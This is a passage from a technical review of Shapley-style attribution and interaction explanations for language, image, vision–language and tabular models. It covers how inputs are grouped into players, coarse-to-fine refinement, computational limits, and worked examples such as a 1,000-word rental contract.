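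In return, the explanation has far fewer players. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) splits prompts into about 15 to 24 sentences and fits a linear model to at most 1,000 masked prompts. For 24 sentences, an explanation up to order 2 has 301 unknowns, so the same number of masked prompts could also cover all pairs of sentences.

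Some methods produce only token scores, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages these within each sentence. For masking methods, it masks whole sentences instead, which takes fewer model runs. The two approaches can rank sentences differently. Suppose one word in a 20-word sentence has an effect of 2 and the rest have none, while each word in a two-word sentence has an effect of 0.5. The longer sentence has the lower average, 0.1 compared with 0.5, but masking it changes the output more, by 2 compared with 1.

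Large units also limit how precisely an explanation can locate a source. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement in a conversation back to the earlier turns it came from. On one of its two benchmarks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 82.7 for finding the right turns but only 48.2 for finding the exact passages, because it returns whole turns. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that sentence-level methods are inadequate when a user wants the source of a specific number, year or name in an answer. Their token-level method was 11–23% more accurate than the alternatives on four benchmarks, though it also differs from them in other ways.

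Retrieved documents are the most natural units for masking. A search system could have returned nine documents instead of ten, so removing one leaves a normal prompt. Sentences depend on each other more. If we delete "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", then "she" in the next sentence, "She moved to Paris in 1891", no longer refers to anyone. The first sentence's score then includes the damage to the second, and a pairwise explanation would list this effect as an interaction between them.

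### Images

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so image methods mask regions rather than individual pixels. The simplest regions are square patches. Another option is superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. The usual algorithm for finding them, SLIC, spaces centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, using a distance that combines colour and position. It then recomputes the centres and repeats the assignment.

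According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), superpixels reduce thousands of pixels to a few hundred regions while preserving important object boundaries. That may be few enough to score each region individually, but it is too many for interactions. Fitting all pairs among 300 superpixels means estimating 45,151 unknowns, compared with 137 for a 4 × 4 grid of patches.

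If a patch contains half of a dog and some grass, its score mixes the two. Superpixels separate them better, but similar colour doesn't guarantee that a region is one object, and the model may still recognise a dog from the outline of a blacked-out region. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that both SLIC superpixels and the rectangular splits in common Shapley software ignore what the image shows. Its method first finds edges, then merges neighbouring segments with similar meaning into larger ones. The paper reports more precise attributions and shorter running times than other Shapley methods.

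### Tables

One-hot encoding turns a category into one column per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Masking these columns separately can produce impossible rows. Suppose a customer lives in Paris and the replacement row describes a customer in Rome. Masking only the Paris column gives a customer who lives in neither city, and masking only the Rome column gives one who lives in both.

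If a linear model has a weight of 2 for Paris and 5 for Rome, and a customer in Paris is compared with a baseline in Rome, the Paris column scores +2 and the Rome column scores −5. The Rome score is hard to explain to a customer who has never lived there. Grouping the columns gives the city a single score of −3, which is the effect of living in Paris instead of Rome. Grouping also needs fewer evaluations, since five variables with ten categories each have 2^50 coalitions of columns but only 32 coalitions of variables. It hides only interactions between categories that can't occur together, so it has almost no drawback.

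Clustering correlated columns is less clear-cut. A common procedure measures the correlation between every pair of columns and builds a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar columns or groups. The analyst then cuts the tree at some height to get the final groups. But correlation can miss nonlinear dependence. If a column x is distributed symmetrically around zero, its correlation with x² is zero, even though x determines x². Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore cluster columns by the maximal information coefficient, which is derived from mutual information and also detects such nonlinear relations.

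Neither measure uses the model, so independent columns can still interact strongly in it, and dependent ones may not interact at all. Clustering by dependence keeps the masked rows plausible, but it can separate columns that have important interactions into different clusters and hide other interactions within a cluster.

Grouping features hides their individual effects, which is sometimes an advantage. A linear model can give two nearly identical columns weights of +3 and −3, so their effects almost cancel on every real row. A single group score near zero is then more informative than two large scores, because the columns rarely change separately. This argument doesn't carry over to words in a sentence, because a writer can delete one word and keep the other.

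### The partition explainer

The partition explainer in SHAP, a widely used software library for Shapley values, works with a tree of groups instead of a single partition. It runs as follows:

1. Evaluate the model with everything masked and with everything visible. The difference is the score of the whole input.
2. Split the input into two groups and evaluate the model with only the first visible and with only the second visible. Each group's score is the average of its effect with the other group masked and its effect with the other group visible.
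3. Split each group in the same way, once for every context from the previous steps, and continue down to single features.

Each level of the tree doubles the number of contexts for a group. A balanced tree with M features needs (2M² + 4)/3 evaluations, which is 12 for four features, 10,924 for 128 and about 699,000 for 1,024. SHAP's *Exact explainer* gives the same quadratic growth, compared with 2^M for ordinary Shapley values. The reduction depends on how balanced the tree is. If every split removes only one feature, the procedure needs all 2^M coalitions. Clustering correlated columns can produce quite lopsided trees.

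The documentation calls the results Owen values. A contributor on GitHub points out that they are Winter values, which extend the Owen value to several levels of groups. The choice of tree affects the scores, just as the choice of partition does. In the four-feature example, where m({1}) = 4, m({1,2}) = −2 and m({1,2,3,4}) = 12, a tree that first separates {1,2} from {3,4} gives features 1 to 4 scores of 6, 2, 3 and 3. A tree that first splits off feature 4 and then feature 3 gives them 4.5, 0.5, 3 and 6.

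Users of SHAP's partition explainer can cap the number of model evaluations, which leaves some groups unsplit. An older version of the *Partition explainer* documentation describes this as acceptable for text and images, where it makes sense to credit a continuous chunk, but undesirable for tables. With no cap, the explainer gives the same answer as the library's exact method on the same tree. For tables, SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* presents a coalition explainer, which gives users more control over the hierarchy.

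### From coarse to fine

Refinement tries to get detailed scores without masking every small unit separately:

1. Score the large units, such as documents or sentences.
2. Open the units with large scores, which means replacing them by their parts.
3. Score the new mixture of small and large units.
4. Repeat until the important units are small enough.

Suppose a text has 20 sentences of six phrases each. Splitting only three sentences into phrases gives 17 sentences and 18 phrases, or 35 players, compared with 120 if every sentence is split. The reduction matters most for interactions, because the number of pairs falls from 7,140 to 595.

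*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) is an early version for long prompts. It explained answers that T5 models gave to questions about retrieved Wikipedia passages, with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens. The method unmasks the documents in random order and counts how often each one changes the generated answer. It then splits each document whose score exceeds a threshold (10% or 30% in the speed tests) into words, and draws new random orders in which these words appear one at a time while the other documents still appear whole. The experiments also used sentences as a level between documents and words.

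With ten documents and 100 random orders, computing ordinary Shapley values took 12 to 20 hours per input on one graphics processor, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. Part of the speedup came from speculative decoding, which uses an earlier answer as a guess and checks in a single step whether the model would repeat it.

Enouen and colleagues also used the document scores to re-rank search results. The area under the recall curve, which measures how early the relevant passages appear, rose from 84.2 to 88.5 on the Natural Questions data set. On the MIRACL data set, it fell from 80.2 to 77.3 with the original labels, which cover few passages, but rose from 84.5 to 86.4 with model-generated labels. These tests measure speed and the ranking of whole documents, so they don't show how often refinement misses an important word.

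*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, which uses a parser to divide text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. When explaining summaries, MExGen rescales sentence scores to between −1 and 1, then further divides up to three sentences whose absolute scores exceed a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. For questions about a short paragraph, it divides only the top-scoring sentence.

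MExGen can use several scoring methods. C-LIME fits a linear model to ten masked inputs per unit, each with at most three units masked. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over contexts in which only units within two positions of it may be masked. Leave-one-out masks one unit at a time. For the text with 20 sentences, C-LIME would take about 200 evaluations for the sentences and 350 for the mixture, compared with 1,200 for scoring all 120 phrases directly.

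Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested 100 articles from each of two news collections and 200 questions from SQuAD. They removed the top-ranked 20% of tokens step by step and measured the area under the curve of the change in output, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP, their name for the partition explainer, received at least as many evaluations.

| Data | Model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
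|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news | DistilBart, 306 million parameters | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM news | Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news | DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news | Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions | Flan-T5-Large, 770 million | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME's advantage was large for DistilBart but small for the two bigger models. On XSUM with DistilBart, C-LIME also beat an implementation of LIME that used the same units, so the choice of units alone doesn't explain this gain. The table doesn't show the effect of refinement separately, because none of these versions of MExGen scored all the small units directly. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred explanations with mixed units and 44% preferred sentences only, but the difference was not statistically significant.

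Both studies used models that are now outdated. The later O-Shap also uses its hierarchy to skip parts of the computation, but for images and tables.

### When effects cancel within a sentence

Suppose sentence A contains two words with effects of +3 and −3, sentence B contains one word with an effect of +1, and the words don't interact. Sentence A's total effect is 0, so refinement splits only sentence B into words. The resulting explanation includes the +1 effect but omits the +3 and −3 effects.

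More evaluations at the sentence level can't reveal the effects inside sentence A. A's coefficient in the quotient game of sentences is 3 − 3 = 0, and A has no interaction with B, so masking all of A never changes the output. Using absolute scores, as MExGen does, doesn't help either, because the effects cancel before the method takes the absolute value. TextGenSHAP counts only increases in an answer's probability, which prevents increases in some contexts from cancelling decreases in others. But a document enters each context as a whole, so the effects of its words can still cancel.

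The usual faithfulness check can also miss the problem. The sentence explanation has an R² of 1 on masks that keep sentences whole, but only 0.05 when single words are masked at random, because sentence A's two words account for 4.5 of the total variance of 4.75.

Testing a few word-level masks before refinement would expose many such cases. If we mask each word of A with probability 1/2 and keep B visible, then half the time exactly one of the two important words remains, and the output changes by 3. Four such masks have a 94% chance of detecting the effect. For a text of 20 sentences, this takes 80 evaluations. It shows which sentences to split into words despite a score near zero, though it doesn't identify the important words.

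### When two sentences are redundant

In the second case, sentences X and Y each contain the answer to a question. The output v is 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 otherwise. Masking either one alone leaves v at 1, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, and refinement does not split either sentence into smaller parts.

L-SHAP has the same problem if X and Y are more than two sentences apart, because it never masks them together when scoring either one. C-LIME can mask them together but rarely does, because a random set of three among 20 sentences contains both only 1.6% of the time. Shapley values do better, since they include contexts with most of the text masked. When sentences are added in random order, whichever of X and Y comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2.

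Even Shapley values can fall below a fixed threshold when there are more copies. If four retrieved documents each contain the answer, each gets 25%, and a threshold of 30% opens none of them. Enouen and colleagues also tested a Banzhaf version in which each document has a 10% chance of being visible. A document then appears without its three copies 73% of the time, so it scores 0.73. This version had the best recall on both data sets. On MIRACL with the original labels, its recall was 82.4, compared with 77.3 for the Shapley version. Redundant passages may partly explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

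An interaction explanation shows that the sentences are redundant. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for X, 1 for Y and −1 for the pair, so the second sentence adds nothing once the first is visible. With three copies, masking any two in the full text still changes nothing. Evaluating each sentence alone finds all the copies and takes one evaluation per sentence, but a lone sentence is a less natural input than a text with one sentence missing. This test fails in the cancellation case, where sentence A has no effect alone or in context. A refinement procedure needs to both evaluate sentences alone and mask them in the full text.

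### How much the choice of groups changes the results

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the grouping while keeping the model and inputs fixed, and those described here score single units, not interactions. The most detailed is *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* by Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026). They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on scanned documents. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms with LIME, which fits a linear model to masked images, and varied only how the page was divided into regions.

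Stability here is the rank correlation between repeated runs with different random masks. The insertion score measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as the top-ranked regions are restored, so higher is better. The deletion score measures how long the confidence lasts as these regions are removed, so lower is better.

| Regions | Stability | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
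| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The table only partly supports Telnoff and colleagues' conclusion that regions should follow the structure of the document. The most stable rankings came from the 4 × 4 grid, which does not follow the text but has only 16 regions. Adding progressively finer grids to the text boxes made the rankings less stable. Much of the difference in stability therefore seems to come from the number of regions rather than their meaning.

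The insertion scores are also hard to compare. When only the text boxes are players, the rest of the page apparently stays visible in every mask. Adding the background as another player lowered the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, probably because the test then starts from a completely black page. R² is similarly hard to compare across divisions of the page, since each division has its own set of masks.

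The stronger evidence for text boxes concerns a known flaw in the data. Many of these documents carry an identification code that gives away their class, and earlier studies found that classifiers rely on it. In a sample of 60 pages, explanations using text boxes ranked the code first on 15. Explanations using SLIC ranked it in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and the code's average rank on the other ten was about 39. SLIC tends to merge the small code with the surrounding background. The comparison includes only pages where text boxes ranked the code first, so it can't show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss. Still, someone who saw only the SLIC explanations for those ten pages would probably not have noticed that the classifier relied on the code.

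Telnoff and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Pihlgren and Främling which, according to its title, finds that segmentation and smoothing affect the quality of image explanations more than the choice of masking method. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) compares several patch sizes on signals used to diagnose machine faults. With the largest patches, the component that indicated the fault was indistinguishable from one that did not. Medium-sized patches still separated them and required less computation than the original resolution.

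*Tokengeist* compares words and sentences as text units on ten conversations from each of its two benchmarks. The better unit depended on the attribution method, and using words took far more runs. The test is too small to support a general rule for choosing text units.

For tables, the closest tests change how a column records its values rather than which columns are grouped together. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that common steps such as sorting a numerical column into bins can substantially change its Shapley scores, even with the same classifier. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) repeats this with a random forest that predicts income, replacing each person's age with a representative value for their age range. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, but the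 Shapley scores changed materially for a large majority. Some of that change is legitimate because the model receives a slightly different age.

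## Where input size becomes the limit

The number of players left after grouping determines which methods can run. Enumerating every coalition becomes impractical at about 25 players because it takes too many evaluations. A regression on all triples has too many coefficients at about a hundred players, and a regression on all pairs does at several hundred. Sparse surrogates avoid both problems, but for hundreds of players they need thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations.

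### Enumerating every coalition

The 25-player ceiling comes from the ProxySHAP benchmark by Thies and colleagues. A 25-player game has 33.6 million coalitions, so evaluating all of them takes about nine hours at one millisecond each, or 39 days at 100 milliseconds each. Each additional player doubles the time, so a model that runs 32 times as fast allows only five more players in the same time. With a language model that takes one second per evaluation, a 15-player game takes about nine hours.

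In return, enumeration gives every interaction under any index, without sampling error or assumptions about the model.

With more than 25 players, Thies and colleagues used synthetic games with known coefficients and models whose structure allows exact calculation. They had no correct scores for the image-and-text model CLIP and measured only how well the explanations predicted the model's behaviour. The largest input in a benchmark may therefore be the largest one whose answers the researchers could check, and a method can often run on larger inputs.

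### Do earlier methods stop at 20 features?

SHAP-IQ uses each evaluation to update every interaction estimate. Butler and colleagues, whose team includes developers of SPEX, write that SHAP-IQ does not scale past about 20 features. That claim is too strong for pairwise interactions but closer to the truth for high-order ones.

The software library shapiq, which Muschalik and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains SHAP-IQ and six other estimators for interactions. The user chooses the highest order and the number of evaluations. Only the library's exact calculator needs to evaluate every coalition, and its developers say it reaches its limit as the number of players grows. The library now also includes an implementation of ProxySPEX, which Thies and colleagues used in their 2026 comparison.

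Published tests of the older estimators are small mainly because researchers computed the correct scores by enumeration. *KernelSHAP-IQ* tests real models with 8 to 16 players, but its synthetic games have 20 and 40 players because their correct scores follow from a formula. Heidari and colleagues later ran the same method on synthetic functions with 50 features, and it took less than half a second per input.

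For 100 players and 20,000 evaluations, SHAP-IQ needs 99 million updates to cover all pairs, which a laptop can do easily. At order 5 there are 75 million sets, which require 1.5 trillion updates. Butler and colleagues were considering such orders, since they cite SPEX's ability to find five-way interactions among 100 features.

Accuracy also declines gradually as the number of players grows, with no abrupt drop at 20. Thies and colleagues derive a variance bound under which the standard deviation of the noise in a pair score can be up to about 5% of the largest output for 20 players and 20,000 evaluations, and up to about 11% for 100 players. Noise at the 11% level is enough to hide many weak interactions.

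### Regression on all pairs or triples

KernelSHAP-IQ fits one order at a time. It estimates the Shapley values by weighted least squares, subtracts their predictions from the measured outputs, and fits the pairwise Shapley interactions to the remainder. For triples, it repeats the subtraction and fits again. Errors in the lower orders carry over into the higher ones. The method provably converges to the correct scores for single features and pairs. For higher orders, it relies on a conjecture that its developers checked numerically but could not prove.

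Each step solves for all sets of one size together, which in a standard implementation requires a square matrix with one row and one column per set. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix takes up this much memory:

| Players | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 MB | 10 MB |
| 50 | 12 MB | 3 GB |
| 100 | 196 MB | 209 GB |
| 200 | 3.2 GB | 14 TB |
| 1,000 | 2 TB | 221,000 TB |

A computer with 64 gigabytes available for this matrix could handle pairs for up to 423 players and triples for up to 82. At order 5, the matrix takes 1.9 gigabytes for 20 players and 162 gigabytes for 30, so a realistic limit for a five-way regression is somewhat above 20 players.

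Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can avoid the memory problem by working with a matrix that has one row per evaluation instead of one per interaction. For a model with all single features and pairs, the entry for two masks is 1 + c + c(c − 1)/2, where c is the number of players visible in both. With 5,000 evaluations, this matrix needs only 200 megabytes, even for 1,000 players. But 5,000 outputs can't determine half a million coefficients, so the result depends mostly on the penalty. Ridge regression also tends to spread an effect over many pairs, so it is poor at finding the few that matter.

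With a slow model, evaluation time usually becomes the limit well before memory does. A full pairwise fit for 400 players has 80,201 unknowns and needs at least that many evaluations, which take 22 hours at one second each.

### Sparse surrogates and the number of evaluations

ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to randomly masked inputs without listing all pairs. Butler and colleagues tested it with α·n·log₂(n) evaluations, where α was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The next table compares the number of evaluations at α = 8 with the minimum for a pairwise regression, which equals the number of unknowns.

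| Players | Unknowns up to pairs | 8·n·log₂(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,276 | 2,258 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 5,315 |
| 200 | 20,101 | 12,230 |
| 500 | 125,251 | 35,863 |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 79,726 |

Up to about 100 players, a pairwise regression can use fewer evaluations than the heaviest ProxySPEX setting, but the sparse method can find larger interactions. Above 100 players, the sparse method also needs fewer evaluations, and the difference grows quickly.

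Butler and colleagues took the formula from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. They say that the theory does not apply directly here, so the formula is not guaranteed to hold. It also assumes that the number of important interactions grows in proportion to the input. They tested texts of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 players. Using the formula for a text of 1,000 words means extrapolating beyond those tests.

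Thies and colleagues used tables with up to 1,776 columns, which form 1.58 million pairs. Their trees do not need to store a score for every pair, because two features can interact in a tree only if they lie on the same path from the root to a leaf. With 2,000 trees of depth 3, at most 48,000 pairs can have a nonzero score. On the tables with more than 1,000 columns, these trees also gave better estimates than the default of 100 trees of depth 6 at every budget tested. ProxySPEX did not benefit from the same change.

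The models behind these large tables were boosted trees, so the result shows only that a tree surrogate can recover the interactions of a large tree model. For language models with hundreds of players, the evidence is prediction accuracy on held-out masks, such as the R² of 0.71 that SPEX reached on the longest film reviews. Nobody has checked the individual interactions against an exact calculation at that length.

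### Exact scores from the model's structure

Some models have a structure that rules out most interactions in advance, so an exact method can handle inputs far too large for enumeration.

TreeSHAP-IQ does this for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. A leaf at depth 6 depends on at most six features, so the method can collect the contributions leaf by leaf, no matter how many columns the table has. It requires a model made of trees that the user can access. In shapiq, TreeSHAP-IQ works with models from scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM. For a neural network, ProxySHAP first has to fit trees to the outputs, and its exact scores describe those trees.

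GraphSHAP-IQ applies to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by repeatedly updating each atom's representation with information from its neighbours. In a network with two layers, an atom's final representation depends only on its neighbourhood, the atoms at most two bonds away, including itself. If the prediction is a linear function of the sum of these representations, atoms that share no neighbourhood cannot interact, and every nonzero Möbius coefficient belongs to a set of atoms within a single neighbourhood. In a chain of 35 atoms, a neighbourhood has at most five members, so GraphSHAP-IQ needs at most 35 × 2⁵ = 1,120 evaluations, compared with 34 billion for a full enumeration.

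Thies and colleagues used GraphSHAP-IQ to compute correct scores for two-layer networks on molecules with up to 35 players. GraphSHAP-IQ saves less computation when the network has more layers or the graph has many connections, because the neighbourhoods are larger. If a nonlinear layer follows the sum, any set of atoms can interact.

TN-SHAP, the tensor-network method of Heidari and colleagues, needs a surrogate that reproduces the model's outputs well. The surrogate must also be multilinear, meaning linear in each player when the others are fixed, and have low rank, meaning that small tables can represent it. The method is fast when these conditions hold. On synthetic functions of 50 features, it took 20 milliseconds per input after fitting, compared with 447 milliseconds for KernelSHAP-IQ.

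Neural networks satisfy the condition only approximately, so Heidari and colleagues fitted the surrogate in a small neighbourhood of the input. They compared its scores with exact ones on a diabetes table, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction. The similarity was 0.994 for single features, 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for triples. A rank-3 surrogate showed a similar pattern on a function with known structure, with an R² of 0.96 for single features and 0.74 for triples. At rank 5, both were at least 0.99. Good single-feature scores therefore do not show that the same surrogate's interaction scores are usable.

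KernelSHAP-IQ also had low similarities on the diabetes table. After 1,000 evaluations it reached 0.633 for pairs, about the same as TN-SHAP, and 0.175 for triples, slightly higher than TN-SHAP. These low scores are surprising because the tables in these tests have at most ten features, and so at most 1,024 coalitions, and a regression fitted to nearly all of them should be close to exact. The two sets of scores may have used different masking, so the comparison is weak evidence about which estimator is better.

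Heidari and colleagues also tested functions of 100 features, only ten of which mattered. With 1,000 evaluations, TN-SHAP recovered an average of 76% to 98% of the important features, depending on the function. The test covered only single features, so the accuracy of TN-SHAP's pair scores at this size is unknown.

### Pairs of words and image patches in CLIP

CLIP measures how well a caption matches an image by turning each into a list of numbers and computing the similarity of the two lists. An explanation with one score per player can highlight a word and an image patch, but it can't show that the model connected them. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced FIxLIP to score all pairs of a word and a patch, as well as pairs of two words or two patches.

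The players are image patches and text tokens. A common version of CLIP divides the image into 7 × 7 patches, so a caption of 10 to 30 tokens brings the total to roughly 60 to 80 players. FIxLIP keeps each player visible with a fixed probability p and fits a constant, a score for each player and a score for each pair to the resulting similarities. At p = 0.5 this is Faith-Banzhaf. FIxLIP also uses p = 0.7, because images with most patches missing become unrecognisable and the model's response to them is little evidence of how it normally behaves.

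CLIP processes images and captions separately, which greatly reduces the computation needed. FIxLIP can run 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions through their respective halves of the model, then combine the outputs into a million similarities. This requires the masks for the two halves to be independent, as they are under these Banzhaf-type weights. It is not known whether the Shapley weights allow the same method. The million similarities are less informative than a million independent evaluations because each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. According to the paper's variance bound, they might measure a surrogate's error no more precisely than 500 independent values would.

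With this method, Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million similarities per input. They tested the pair scores by combining images of different objects into one picture and naming the objects in the caption. A good explanation should give positive interactions between a word and the patches that show its object, and negative interactions between the word and the other patches. The table gives the share of interaction strength with the right sign, averaged over 500 inputs. Random scores would get 0.25.

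| Method | One object | Four objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, a saliency map | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP, word–patch pairs only | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods without pair scores are almost bound to score low on this test, because they can't show which word belongs to which patch. XCLIP did best with four objects. On ordinary captioned images, though, FIxLIP was much better at finding players whose removal changed the similarity, probably because XCLIP leaves out single effects and pairs within the image or the caption. In one example, the strongest interaction joined the word "doll" to a patch showing the printed word "dollar", so the model had matched the image to the caption for the wrong reason.

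Larger inputs were difficult even with this budget. For a 30-token caption, a version of CLIP with a 14 × 14 grid of patches has 226 players and 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues therefore select the 72 players with the largest individual scores and estimate only the 2,556 pairs among them. This filter can discard a word that interacts strongly with particular patches if its effects cancel on average. They also report that faithfulness falls as the number of players rises.

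Thies and colleagues repeated the experiment on 200 captioned images with 60 to 72 players and much smaller budgets, from 1,000 to 100,000 runs of CLIP. The pairwise model has 2,629 unknowns at 72 players, so 1,000 ordinary evaluations are too few to determine it, while 100,000 are plenty. As described earlier, ProxySHAP beat the pairwise regression in this test, which suggests that a tree surrogate can work better when evaluations are scarce, even if there are few enough players to list all the pairs easily. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model of the same type as CLIP.

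### A prompt of 1,000 words and 5,000 evaluations

Suppose a prompt contains a rental contract of 1,000 words in 50 sentences, and we ask a language model whether the tenant owes a late fee. Sentence 7 sets the fee, sentence 31 exempts payments up to five days late, and sentence 44 gives the date of the payment. The correct answer depends on all three. We have time for 5,000 evaluations, which take 83 minutes at one second each.

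| Explanation | What it requires | Within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,001 unknowns | yes |
| Word pairs | 500,501 unknowns, including 499,500 pairs | no |
| ProxySPEX on words, heaviest setting | about 79,700 evaluations | no |
| Sentence pairs | 1,276 unknowns | yes |
| Sentence pairs and triples | 20,876 unknowns | no |
| ProxySPEX on sentences, heaviest setting | about 2,260 evaluations | yes |
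| All interactions among 12 groups | 4,096 evaluations | yes |

Scoring single words leaves about five evaluations per unknown. It might point to the date and to words such as "five" and "exempt", but it can't show that the model combined them. A tree surrogate on words could in principle find the combination, but 5,000 evaluations correspond to α = 0.5 in the ProxySPEX formula, a quarter of the smallest value that Butler and colleagues tested. Any interaction it found would be a guess to check with further evaluations. SPEX exceeds the budget even for sentences, since it takes 27,648 evaluations for 50 players.

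With sentence pairs, there are almost four evaluations per unknown. The explanation would give a positive or negative score to each pair among sentences 7, 31 and 44. If the model uses all three together, the pair scores contain parts of one larger interaction, but a reader can't tell this from the scores. A reader also can't tell from the fit which words in sentence 31 matter.

Adding triples would let us identify the right set of sentences, but 20,876 unknowns are more than four times the budget. Merging neighbouring sentences into 25 groups of two would reduce the number of unknowns to 2,626, which fits the budget. The result would be a triple of sentence pairs, and we would have to find out separately which sentence in each pair was responsible.

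Running ProxySPEX on sentences can find the three-way interaction directly and leaves about 2,740 evaluations for other uses. Its trees rely on smaller effects to find the interaction, and the contract probably has them, because the sentence that sets the fee should affect the answer in many contexts.

The 12 groups could consist of ten groups of four sentences and two of five. Enumerating all subsets of the groups gives their interactions exactly, up to order 12. In the example, sentences 7, 31 and 44 fall into groups 2, 8 and 11, so the explanation would contain a three-way interaction among these groups, but it would not show which of their 13 sentences matter. If all three sentences had been in the same group, their interaction would have been included in that group's score and not shown separately.

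For this budget, sentences are the best starting point. We could use 2,500 evaluations to fit both the pairwise regression and the trees, 500 for testing, and 2,000 to examine individual sentences more closely.

### Checks that expose a bad choice

The 500 test masks must not be used to fit the surrogate or choose its settings. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, an R² of 0.8 estimated from 500 masks has a standard error of about 0.02. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 test masks per input. Comparing several surrogates on the same masks can reveal different mistakes.

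With 20,876 coefficients, the regression on sentence triples can perfectly match the 2,500 outputs used for fitting, but it would fail on the test masks. If a pairwise fit predicts outputs on the test masks no better than a fit with only single scores, its pair scores are mostly noise or too small to matter.

If the trees predict clearly better than the pairwise fit, that suggests interactions among three or more sentences. If the contract example were a pure AND of three sentences, the best pairwise fit would have an R² of 0.86, while accurate trees would come close to 1. That gap would be easy to see with 500 masks. If neither surrogate predicts well, there may be too many interactions of similar size, or a few large ones that neither method can find.

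An interaction that requires ten particular sentences to be present is more likely than not to be inactive in all 500 random masks. The test set should therefore also include lightly masked prompts and the full prompt, with errors reported separately for each.

Testing the 12 groups on more group masks is pointless, because enumeration already covers all of them and the R² is 1 by construction. The 904 remaining evaluations are better used on masks that split the groups. A simple way to predict the output for these masks is to multiply each interaction by the visible fractions of its groups, so that a group with two of its four sentences visible counts as half present. Large errors mean that the sentences within a group differ in importance or interact, so the groups are too coarse for questions about sentences.

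The word-level test from the previous section, which checks for effects inside a sentence, takes 200 evaluations here, or four masks for each of the 50 sentences. If the output changes a lot for sentence 31, some of the remaining evaluations can be used on its words. Treating its 20 words as separate players and merging the other 49 sentences into 12 groups gives 32 players. A model with terms up to pairs then has 529 unknowns, so 1,500 evaluations are enough to fit it and another 300 are enough to test it.
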